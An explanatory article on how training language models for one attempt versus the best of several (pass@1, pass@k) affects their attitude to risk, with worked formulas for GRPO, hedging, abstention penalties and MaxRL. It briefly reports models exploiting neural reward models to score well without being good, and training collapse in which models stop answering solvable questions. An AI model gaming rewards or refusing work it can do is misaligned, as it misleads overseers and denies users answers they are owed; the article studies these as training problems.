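# How training for one attempt or for the best of several shapes an AI model's attitude to risk

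## Pass/fail rewards, single and repeated attempts, and the meaning of risk

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks where a program can check whether an answer is right. The model writes several answers to one problem, the program marks each one pass or fail, and an optimisation step makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. The method suits mathematics problems with a known answer, programming exercises with test cases, and formal proofs. In *CurveRL*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call it the main reason for the emergence of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

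Engineers who set up such training must decide what counts as success. They can score each attempt separately, which trains the model to make a single attempt succeed as often as possible, or they can count a batch of attempts as a success if any of them passes. Several papers from 2025 describe this choice in terms of risk, saying that training for a single attempt produces cautious models and training for the best of several produces adventurous ones. How far that is true depends a good deal on what "risk" means.

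### One training step

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning a raw language model into a usable assistant. Until then, reinforcement learning for language models had relied mostly on human preferences. People compared pairs of answers, a second neural network (the reward model) learned to predict their choices, and the language model was trained to get high scores from the reward model. RLVR keeps the training procedure but replaces the reward model with a verifier, a fixed program that returns 1 or 0.

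*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one large training run. Each training step sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A rule compared final answers to mathematics questions with the known ones, and a compiler ran answers to programming questions against test cases. A further reward covered only the layout of the response. The developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because a model under heavy training tends to find answers that score well without being good. Over the run, the average success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

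Between the marks and the change in the model stands a number called the advantage, which sets how far training raises or lowers the probability of each sampled answer. The usual recipe for computing it is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.) If the $G$ answers to one question receive the scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, then answer $i$ has the advantage

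$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose 4 of 16 answers pass. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing answer about −0.58. Training then shifts each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage, but caps the size of the shift and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. If all 16 answers pass or all fail, every score equals the mean, so the question contributes nothing to that step.

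The older algorithm, PPO, compares each score with a prediction from a second network, which is often as large as the model itself and has to be trained too. GRPO compares each score with the group's average instead. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), this roughly halves the memory and computation needed for training, which partly explains GRPO's popularity.

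GRPO calculates one advantage for the whole answer and applies it to every token. If a passing answer includes a needless second check of the arithmetic, GRPO reinforces that check as much as the step that solved the problem.

### Pass@1, pass@k and max@k

Write $p$ for the success rate on a given problem, the probability that one attempt at it passes. Pass@1 is the average of $p$ over problems, and it is what standard RLVR maximises. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts passes. All $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so on one problem

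$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k,$$

and the figure for a whole set of problems is again the average.

| Success rate on the problem | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.99998 |

A model that solves a problem one time in ten has about a four in five chance of solving it at least once in sixteen attempts. On the easier problem, the first four attempts provide nearly all of the gain from sixteen.

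The formula assumes that attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states this assumption explicitly because people who use the metric for other purposes tend to violate it. If a coding agent reads its own error message and tries again, both tries count as one attempt, because the second depends on the first.

Pass@k began as a way to score code generators. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, took it from a 2019 study by Kulal and colleagues and put it on a sound statistical footing. They sampled $n = 200$ programs per exercise, counted the number $c$ that passed the tests, and computed

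$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ programs that contain at least one passing program. (Simply putting the measured success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives a figure that is too low on average.) Codex solved 28.8% of 164 exercises with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. The second number presupposes somebody, or some program, able to pick out the working solution. Where a user can run tests, that is a fair assumption. Where nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one, a high pass@100 is worth little.

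In 2025 the score became a training objective. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) appeared in March. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) followed in May with *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, which traces the idea of maximising an expected best score back to work from 2022. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) present the simplest version in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*. They split the sampled answers into groups of $k$, give each group the highest reward that any member earned, compute advantages between groups, and assign each answer its group's advantage. A wrong answer therefore gets credit when it shares a group with a right one, which cannot happen when each answer is scored alone.

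Some tasks have graded scores, such as the fraction of tests that a program passes. For these tasks, the counterpart of pass@k is max@k, the expected best score among $k$ attempts. When the only scores are 0 and 1, the best score is 1 exactly when at least one attempt passes, so max@k equals pass@k.

### Sure scores and gambles

Economists define attitudes to risk by how people choose between certain and uncertain rewards. For example, someone might choose between 5 points for certain and a coin flip that gives 10 points or nothing. Both are worth 5 points on average. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between them. A risk-averse person takes the certain 5 points, and would accept somewhat less. A risk-seeking person flips the coin, and would need more than 5 points for certain to give up the flip. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang,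 Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same scale to training objectives: the mean reward is risk-neutral, the maximum reward is the risk-seeking extreme, and the minimum reward is the risk-averse extreme.

Scoring only the best of several attempts makes a training objective more risk-seeking. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which policy A has an average score of 6 and policy B an average of 5, so a trainer who maximises the average picks A. With two attempts each, and only the better one counting, A still averages 6 but B averages 7.5. These numbers would arise if A always scored 6 and B scored 10 or 0 with equal chance, since two tries at B produce at least one 10 three times in four. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the usual training objective risk-neutral and pass@k and max@k risk-seeking.

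A trainer who maximises the average score is risk-neutral, not risk-averse, and so is indifferent between the sure 5 and the coin flip. Nothing in that objective penalises a spread of outcomes. If models trained on pass@1 do behave cautiously, their caution needs an explanation other than the reward favouring safe bets.

### Three quantities under one word

Researchers use "risk" for at least three quantities: the spread of one attempt's score, the spread of success rates across problems, and the variety of methods a model tries. A claim that is true of one can be false of another.

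In the textbook sense, risk is the spread of one attempt's score, as in the coin flip. Walder and Karkhanis illustrate it with a toy model whose "policy" is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and training can move only its mean. A draw $x$ between 0 and 1 scores $x^2$, and anything above 1 scores zero, so the best draw is just below 1. When a single draw counts, the best mean keeps a margin below 1. When the best of $k$ draws counts, the best mean moves towards 1 as $k$ grows, because draws above 1 do no harm if another lands just below it. They describe the larger-$k$ solution as more risk tolerant, and the term is exact here. But the example depends on graded scores. With pass/fail scores, the success rate $p$ fully determines the spread (the variance is $p(1-p)$), so two attempts with the same success rate are equally risky.

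Two benchmarks or training sets can have the same pass@1 but different pass@k because their success rates are spread differently over problems. Suppose half the problems in one set have $p = 0.1$ and half have $p = 0.5$, while every problem in another has $p = 0.3$. Pass@1 is 0.30 for both, but pass@4 is 0.64 for the uneven set and 0.76 for the even one, and pass@16 is 0.91 and nearly 1, respectively. The curve $1-(1-p)^k$ is steep at low success rates and flattens out at high ones, so lowering a low success rate reduces pass@k more than raising a high one by the same amount increases it. Yang (2026) illustrates the steepness at low success rates in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. A problem with a success rate of 0.01 yields at least one pass in 256 attempts with probability 0.92, compared with 0.025 for a success rate of 0.0001.

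Training can create such a spread where there was none. Yang reports two problems from the 2024 AIME that a base model solved equally often, 14 times in 128. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one of them 105 times in 128 and never solved the other. The average success rate on the pair rose from 0.11 to 0.41, while pass@16, by the formula, fell from about 0.84 to 0.50. The pair was hand-picked as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such splits are, but it does show that pass@1 can nearly quadruple while pass@k falls. This can't happen on a single problem, because raising $p$ also raises pass@k. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that the conflict comes from averaging, because the training directions for pass@1 and pass@k agree on each problem but can disagree when averaged over many.

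So pass@k, the "risk-seeking" objective, is risk-averse when the gamble is over which problem comes up. It rates an even set of success rates above an uneven one with the same average. Sun and colleagues call an emphasis on hard problems risk-seeking, because the more risk-seeking an objective is about the score of a single attempt, the more it shifts training towards problems with low success rates. That is mathematically correct. But the objective at the far end of their scale averages the logarithm of the success rate, so it ranks $p = 0.23$ on every problem above the mixture of 0.1 and 0.5, whose average is 0.30. An economist would call that preference risk-averse. Both labels are defensible, because Sun and colleagues are describing the gamble over the score of a single attempt, and the economist is describing the gamble over which problem comes up.

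Variety of methods is a difference in what the attempts contain, not in how they score. A model may attack a geometry problem with coordinates every time, or sometimes with coordinates and sometimes with similar triangles. In the Codex paper, Chen and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 when one sample counted and 0.8 when a hundred did, which they attributed to the greater diversity of the samples at the higher temperature. The 2025 paper on pass@k training makes a similar argument about the model itself, that a "smart" policy with $k$ tries would produce different solutions instead of $k$ near-copies.

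Pass@k depends on a model's success rate on each problem, not on how varied its attempts are. If two models have the same success rate on every problem, they have the same pass@k at every $k$, even if one always uses a single method and the other uses five. A higher temperature can therefore help with a hundred samples only by changing the success rates, presumably by raising some that were close to zero. Whether the added variety helps depends on which rates it changes.

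In 2025, Chen, Qin and colleagues wrote that pass@1 training causes policies to "prefer conservative actions" and that pass@k training improves exploration. Jiang and colleagues, in the same year, described an exploration dilemma, in which training improves single-attempt accuracy by concentrating the model on a few similar solutions. A model can be conservative in the sense of using few different methods even when its training objective is strictly neutral about the spread of scores. It is still unclear which of the three quantities pass@1 training changes, and how.

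A model that goes back over its work looks cautious in the everyday sense, and *DeepSeek-R1* records that answers grew longer during training and came to include more reflection and verification. Because this checking happens within an attempt and $k$ counts separate attempts, it is not obvious that a change in one should affect the other.

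## Where a risk attitude can come from when the only scores are 0 and 1

### One problem, no disagreement

On a single pass/fail problem with independent attempts, the policy with the higher pass@1 also has the higher pass@k, because pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$, which rises with $p$, the pass@1 score.

Giving the trainer a taste for risk changes nothing. Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function $u$, which assigns a value to each score, and they compare gambles by expected utility. With only two scores, the expected utility of a policy is

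$$(1-p)\,u(0) + p\,u(1) = u(0) + p\,[u(1)-u(0)],$$

which rises with $p$ as long as a pass is worth more than a fail. A cautious person's utility curve bends one way between the lowest and the highest score, and a gambler's bends the other way. A pass/fail problem has no scores in between for the bend to act on. The exponential utility with which Jiang and colleagues move from risk aversion to risk seeking therefore puts policies for one such problem in the same order at every setting.

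The same holds for an objective that looks extremely risk-averse. In *OrderGrad*, Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026) sort the scores of $k$ attempts from lowest to highest and put a weight on each rank. Putting all the weight on the top rank gives pass@k, while putting it all on the bottom rank gives $p^k$, the probability that every attempt passes. The policy with the highest $p$ also has the highest $p^k$.

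So pass@k by itself does not guarantee variety. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that best-of-several training with one fixed reward function always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it gives the same answer every time. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, study the simplest case, a choice between a right and a wrong option, and find that the best policy always picks the right one, however many tries count. The number of tries affects only how training reaches that policy. More tries flatten the objective near $p = 1$, so training slows down as the model becomes reliable, and the model keeps trying other options for longer.

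One common ingredient of training does separate the two objectives on a single problem: the penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, solve for the policy that best balances pass@k against this penalty. It is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta_{\text{eff}}}\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1}},$$

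where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ is 1 or 0, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $p^*$ is the success rate that results. Suppose the reference model passes half the time and $\beta$ is 0.5. Solving the equation gives a success rate of 0.88 for $k = 1$ and 0.61 for $k = 4$. With four attempts, extra reliability on a fairly easy problem adds too little to pay for the drift, and training stops earlier.

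The formula multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so the passing answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. If three quarters of a model's correct solutions to a geometry problem used coordinates before training, three quarters still do at the optimum, whether $k = 1$ or $k = 100$. In practice, training on small samples may well miss this optimum and lose the rarer methods by chance, but the pass@1 objective does not reward that loss.

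### Two methods and no way to tell which applies

The agreement between the objectives breaks down when a model faces many problems and can't tell which method each one needs. Take an invented case, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Method A always solves 60% of the problems in a training set and never solves the rest. Method B always solves the other 40%. Nothing in the wording of a problem gives the model a clue, so it uses A with the same probability $q$ on all of them. Its success rate is $q$ on the first group and $1-q$ on the second, and

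$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - 0.6\,(1-q)^k - 0.4\,q^k.$$

| Attempts (k) | Best q | Pass@k at that q | Pass@1 at that q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.996 | 0.50 |

With one attempt, each use of B swaps a 60% chance for a 40% chance, so the model should always use A. With several attempts, repeating A is pointless, because a problem that defeats A once will defeat it every time. A policy of pure A stays at 0.60 however many attempts it gets. The best mix satisfies

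$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/(k-1)},$$

so with two attempts the odds of using A equal the odds that A is the right method, and with more attempts the mix moves towards half and half.

Hedging can raise the expected reward when only the best of several draws counts. Nishimori and colleagues give a published example in which one of two slot machines pays out, and the player thinks there is a 0.75 probability that it is the second. With one draw, the player should always choose the second machine. By their formula, the best probability of choosing it drops to 0.75 with two draws and 0.57 with five.

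Hedging can make a model much worse for a user who runs one attempt and has no checker. In a variant of the invented example, A solves 90% of the problems and B solves the other 10%. The best policy for eight attempts uses A only 58% of the time. Compared with always using A, this raises pass@8 from 0.90 to 0.998 but lowers pass@1 from 0.90 to 0.56.

Independent sampling is also an inefficient way to hedge. In the 60/40 example, one attempt with each method would solve every problem, but two independent draws at $q = 0.6$ use the same method twice 52% of the time, so pass@2 reaches at most 0.76. Drawing one attempt from each of two policies that use different methods would avoid this repetition.

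A model can hedge in this way without liking risk. A policy that always chooses A succeeds every time on some problems and never on others, whereas the hedged policy has success rates of 0.6 and 0.4 on those same two groups. Hedging here is like holding shares in two companies because either might fail. Nishimori and colleagues similarly distinguish their objective from risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, which builds in a preference about random outcomes. Their objective responds to not yet knowing which action is good.

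A language model in RLVR can face that kind of ignorance only because of its own limits. The verifier gives the same mark to the same answer every time, which Nishimori and colleagues list as the main difference between their setting and reasoning tasks for language models. A model that learned to recognise which problems need A and which need B would score 1.00 on a single attempt and have no reason to hedge. If two problems look alike to the model, though, it uses the same mixture of methods on both. Matrenok and colleagues include the same condition when they say that best-of-$k$ objectives encourage "hedging the bets" given limited expressivity. Hedging should therefore be most useful on unfamiliar kinds of problem and fade as the model learns to tell them apart.

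A similar fading occurs in a small experiment by Nishimori and colleagues. A simulated player chose among ten slot machines for 1,000 rounds, updated its beliefs after each payout, and each time adopted the policy that was best for two or three draws under those beliefs. The player spread its choices while it knew little and concentrated them as evidence came in. Its losses relative to the best machine grew more and more slowly, at a pace comparable to two standard methods for this problem.

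Hedging also differs from mere randomness. An entropy bonus, a common way to keep a model's answers varied, is an extra reward for spreading probability widely. GX-Chen and colleagues note that the best policy under such a bonus gives some probability to every answer, including very bad ones. They also prove that if $m$ reward functions are equally likely, and each favours a different single answer, the best policy for two or more attempts gives each of those answers probability $1/m$ and gives zero to answers that none of the reward functions favour.

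### Failures that repeat

Pass@k, often described as an objective that favours bold bets, specifically favours bets that a model can lose on one attempt and win on the next. In another invented example, one method has a 50% chance of passing on every problem, and each attempt is independent. A second method always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest. With eight attempts per problem, the first method's pass rate rises from 0.50 to 0.996, while the second's stays at 0.40.

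The comparison is starker if the all-or-nothing method solves 60% of the problems. It then scores higher than the steady method on pass@1, 0.60 to 0.50, but lower on pass@2, 0.60 to 0.75. So pass@1, supposedly the cautious objective, favors the method whose success depends entirely on which problem turns up.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* shows that, for a given pass@1, pass@k is always between pass@1 and $1-(1-\text{pass@1})^k$. If pass@1 is 0.40, pass@8 can range from 0.40, for the all-or-nothing method, to 0.98, for a method that passes 40% of the time on every problem. Training can move a model towards the lower limit, as it did on Yang's two competition problems.

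A long shot can therefore be worth a lot or very little under pass@k. Suppose a method has a 10% success rate overall. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance, as when a proof search sometimes happens on the right lemma, at least one of eight attempts succeeds 57% of the time. If the method is a trick that always works on one problem in ten and never on the rest, eight attempts solve only 10% of problems.

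Such a trick may still be worth including in a mixture, as method B was, but only if it solves problems that the other methods miss. If B solved 40% of the problems, all of them among the 60% that A solves, the best policy would be to use only A for every $k$. Two methods that look quite different add nothing to each other if they fail on the same problems, so the number of distinct methods is a poor guide to how much further attempts will help.

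### Graded scores bring back the gamble

With graded scores, the best-of-$k$ objective becomes risk-seeking in the textbook sense. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one method always scores 0.6 and another scores 1.0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. The sure method has the higher average, 0.6 to 0.3. If only the best attempt counts, the sure method is still ahead with two attempts, 0.6 to 0.51, but the gamble scores 0.66 on average with three and 0.76 with four. The model here knows everything about both methods and all problems are alike, so its preference for the gamble can't be hedging.

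In the toy problem of Walder and Karkhanis, draws come from a normal distribution, and the score drops sharply when a draw exceeds 1. When a single draw counts, a numerical solution puts the best mean at about 0.86, and about 8% of draws exceed 1. When the best of eight counts, the best mean is about 0.97, and 38% of draws exceed 1. If exceeding 1 meant a crashed server or a broken part, training for the best of eight would make that failure more than four times as frequent as training for a single draw.

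Matrenok and colleagues' mathematics explains why graded scores behave differently. They show that the best policy for max@k, again with a drift penalty, is the one that ordinary single-attempt training would produce on transformed scores. The slope of the transformation at a score $r$ is

$$k\,F(r)^{k-1},$$

where $F(r)$ is the probability that an answer from the optimal policy scores $r$ or less. The formula reflects the fact that an improvement at $r$ matters only if the other $k-1$ attempts all did no better. Since $F$ grows with $r$, the slope grows too, and the curve bends upwards. An upward-bending utility curve is what economists mean by risk seeking. With scores of 0 and 1 the bend disappears, because only the distance between the two transformed scores matters. That distance is one number per problem, $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$, and it changes how hard training pushes on the problem without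 changing the order of its answers.

Graded scores and ignorance can also combine to shape a policy's attitude to risk. Nishimori and colleagues compare a machine that always pays 2 with a long shot that pays 1 on average. The long shot's prize varies from 1 to 10, with the chance of winning adjusted to keep the average at 1, and it pays on both of two draws or on neither. If the prize is 2 or less, the best policy never chooses the long shot. If the prize is 10, their formula has the policy choose it 31% of the time, even though it pays half as much on average as the safe machine. A policy trained with an entropy bonus chooses it 27% of the time in their set-up, whether the prize is 1 or 10.

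Turning partial scores into a pass or a fail already involves a decision about risk. Suppose one way of writing a program always passes 60% of the tests, while another passes all of them 30% of the time and none otherwise. The first passes more tests on average. But if a program must pass every test to succeed, the first way never succeeds and the second succeeds 30% of the time, so even pass@1 favours the gamble. If passing half the tests were enough, the first way would succeed every time. Much of what looks like a model's attitude to partial success may therefore come from where the pass mark is set, before anyone chooses $k$.

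### No charge for a wrong answer

Pass@1 gives a model no reason to hold back when unsure, as a cautious person would. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so a guess with any chance of being right is better than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, state a small theorem that abstaining is never optimal under pass/fail grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer. They also found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Pass@k gives no reason to abstain either, since at k = 8, seven wrong answers and one right one count as a full success.

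Their remedy is to set a price. The instructions name a confidence level $t$, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose answer is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. At $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points. A trainer can thus get cautious behaviour from a completely risk-neutral objective, provided that errors cost something.

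Scoring only the best of several attempts would undo much of the caution that a penalty for wrong answers creates. Suppose each attempt at a problem independently has a 10% chance of being right, and a wrong answer loses 9 points. With single-attempt scoring, the model should never answer. If only the best of eight attempts counts, a single "I don't know" cancels the penalty for all the wrong answers, and the best policy is to answer about 56% of the time. Anyone who wants both several attempts and caution about errors has to penalize each wrong answer separately.

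Later experiments support the basic point. In *TruthRL* (2025), training with a two-valued reward quickly reduced abstention almost to zero, while a three-valued reward (right, abstaining, wrong) kept it at a meaningful level. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives full reward for a right answer or an explicit expression of uncertainty, and none for a wrong answer. Always abstaining would earn a perfect score, yet the trained model, Qwen3-8B, still answered about 45% of the questions in PopQA, a factual question set. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, and its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

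However, penalising wrong answers doesn't reliably produce the behaviour that the penalty implies. According to *KARL* (2026), rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer can lead a model to abstain on everything early in training and never recover. This happens because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If 15 of 16 answers are wrong and one is an abstention, the abstention has an advantage of about +3.87, so training strongly favours abstaining on problems where the model hasn't yet found a right answer. Once all 16 answers are abstentions, their scores are equal and learning stops.

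Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyse this collapse mathematically in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. The collapse requires that answering everything would lose points on average, and that the decision to answer depends on machinery the model uses for all problems. Training then makes the model less likely to answer any problem, including those it can solve. The drift penalty, which should pull the model back, weakens along with the reward signal as answers become rare. In their tests, ten training steps were enough for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to stop answering questions it could still solve. They also find that once a typical group contains at most one answer, GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty's size. A penalty of 4.5 points should make a model abstain below 82% confidence, but when answers are this rare,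 training pushes it to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%.

Their alternative is to have the model answer every question and state how confident it is. Training rewards correct answers and also scores the stated confidence $c$ by $1-(Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an honest estimate scores best on average. After training, the operator sets a confidence threshold for withholding answers. In their experiments, this raised coverage, accuracy and calibration together. The later *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) lets the model decide when to abstain but trains it to follow a stated target. Earlier work with fixed penalties had trained a separate model for each level of caution.

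## How each objective divides learning between easy and hard problems

On a single pass/fail problem, training for one attempt and training for several favour the same policy. But a training run uses one model for thousands of problems, so every update is a compromise among them. The number of attempts, $k$, changes how much each problem counts in that compromise.

### The weight on a problem

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the objective fastest. Write $\nabla p$ for the gradient of the success rate on one problem. Since pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$, the chain rule gives

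$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k\,(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

For $k=1$ the factor in front is 1, so pass@1 weights every problem's gradient equally. For larger $k$ the weight depends on how often the model solves the problem. The part $(1-p)^{k-1}$ is the probability that the other $k-1$ attempts all fail, which is the only case in which one more success makes a difference. At $k=8$ the weight is about 3.8 for a problem with $p=0.1$, 0.06 at $p=0.5$, and less than a millionth at $p=0.9$. It equals 1 at a success rate of about 0.26, so training for eight attempts gives more weight than pass@1 to problems below that rate and less to problems above it.

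GRPO also weights problems unequally. It divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for pass/fail marks, so its weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Maximum likelihood, the standard principle for training on labelled examples, is another natural choice. It maximises $\log p$, the logarithm of the probability of a right answer, so its weight is the derivative, $1/p$.

| Success rate | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | GRPO | Maximum likelihood |
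|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 7.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.0000008 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | almost 0 | 10 | 1.0 |

Only the proportions within a column matter, because a different learning rate would rescale the whole column.

The weights in the GRPO column rise at both ends. In *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) show that the objective with these weights is the average over problems of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, leaving aside GRPO's caps on step size and its drift penalty. On that scale, raising a success rate from 0.01 to 0.11 adds 0.48, from 0.45 to 0.55 adds 0.20, and from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 0.48. Most of what researchers call pass@1 training therefore optimizes a somewhat different objective, which puts extra value on turning fairly reliable solutions into near-certain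 ones.

The weights alone exaggerate how much the hardest problems contribute, because $\nabla p$ itself shrinks when successes are rare. Thrampoulidis and colleagues write it as $p(1-p)$ times the difference between two average directions, one that makes the right answers more likely and one that makes the wrong answers more likely. If that difference is about the same size on every problem, which is a simplification, the pull of a problem on the model is its weight times $p(1-p)$. For pass@k this comes to

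$$k\,p\,(1-p)^k,$$

which is largest at $p = 1/(k+1)$, or 11% for $k=8$. A problem with a success rate of 0.01 has a pull of 0.07 under pass@8, well below the 0.34 of a problem at 0.1. Pass@1 and GRPO both pull hardest at 50%. Under maximum likelihood the pull is $1-p$, so it keeps growing as problems get harder.

### Maximum likelihood as a sum of pass@k terms

Pass@k and maximum likelihood are closely related. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, start from the standard series for the logarithm,

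$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Each $(1-p)^k$ is one minus pass@k, so taking gradients gives

$$\nabla \log p = \nabla\,\text{pass@}1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\,\text{pass@}2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\nabla\,\text{pass@}3 + \dots$$

The coefficients 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are the terms of the harmonic series. The weight formula confirms the result, since the $k$-th term contributes $(1-p)^{k-1}$ and these contributions add up to $1/p$. Ordinary pass@1 training keeps only the first term.

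Nobody can estimate infinitely many terms from a few samples, so Tajwar and colleagues stop after $T$ of them, which gives the weight

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}.$$

With $T=16$, a problem at $p=0.01$ has a weight of about 15 instead of 100, while one at $p=0.5$ still has a weight of 2. MaxRL needs only a small change to the usual calculation. The simplest pass@1 estimate adds up the gradients of the passing attempts and divides by the number of attempts, whereas MaxRL divides by the number of passes. If one attempt in 16 passes, it counts 16 times as much as it would in the pass@1 estimate, and if all 16 pass, the two estimates are the same.

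Tajwar and colleagues prove that with $N$ attempts this estimate is correct on average for the series cut off at $T=N$. The version they use in practice also subtracts an average over all attempts and skips problems that no attempt solved, which shifts the cut-off to $N-1$. Extra attempts in ordinary training give a more accurate estimate of the same objective, while in MaxRL they also move the objective closer to maximum likelihood.

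Image classification allows a direct test because the likelihood can be computed exactly. Tajwar and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning made little progress from a low starting success rate, even with very many samples per image. MaxRL, given enough samples, closely followed exact maximum-likelihood training. On mathematics, they trained two small Qwen3 models and compared the methods on four benchmarks. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO, and its pass@k exceeded both GRPO's and the untrained model's in seven of the eight comparisons.

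Tajwar and colleagues also tracked success rates on individual problems. GRPO and a plainer pass@1 method pushed these rates towards 0 or 1, as in the two competition problems Yang reported, while MaxRL kept them spread out. They suspect that GRPO's rising weight on very easy problems contributes to its losses in pass@k, but did not test this.

Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, examines how much extra weight to give hard problems, using the family of weights $p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma=0$ is ordinary pass@1, $\gamma=1$ is maximum likelihood, and larger values favour hard problems even more. Large exponents can make updates noisy. If one attempt in 32 passes, ordinary training multiplies that attempt's gradient by 1/32 and MaxRL multiplies it by 1, but by Zheng's formula the multiplier at $\gamma=2$ is 16.5, so a single lucky answer can dominate the update. Zheng concludes that the best exponent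 depends on the score a developer cares about, how readily each problem responds to training, and the noise. The argument is mathematical and doesn't include training runs on language models, so it gives a reason for caution about large exponents but doesn't establish which exponent works best.

### From marks to advantages

An algorithm has no access to $p$, so it has to calculate advantages from the marks on a handful of attempts. Chen and colleagues developed three versions of this calculation, which are easiest to follow with an example where two of eight attempts at a problem pass and $k=4$.

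Their first version, described earlier, gives each attempt the advantage of its group, here one of two groups of four. If both passing attempts land in the same group, that group scores 1 and the other scores 0. All four attempts in the first group, including the two that failed, then get an advantage of +1, and the four in the other group get −1. If the passing attempts land in different groups, which happens four times in seven, both groups score 1 and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

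The second version uses bootstrap sampling, which draws groups at random from the same eight attempts, so one attempt can belong to several groups. Each attempt's advantage is the sum of the advantages of its groups. This forms more groups from the same number of attempts, but the random draw still adds some noise.

The third version removes the luck by averaging over every possible group. There are $\binom{8}{4}=70$ groups of four, and $\binom{6}{4}=15$ of them contain only wrong answers. The average group score is therefore 55/70, or 0.786, and the standard deviation is 0.410. A right answer makes every group it joins pass, so its advantage is

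$$\frac{1-0.786}{0.410} = +0.52.$$

A wrong answer belongs to 35 groups, of which 25 pass thanks to somebody else. Its average group score is 0.714, slightly below the overall average, and its advantage is

$$\frac{0.714-0.786}{0.410} = -0.17.$$

Ordinary GRPO gives a right answer an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong answer −0.58 on the same marks. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of passes, with the right answer's advantage listed first.

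| Passes out of 8 | GRPO (k = 1) | Chen and colleagues (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1.00 / −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.52 / −0.17 |
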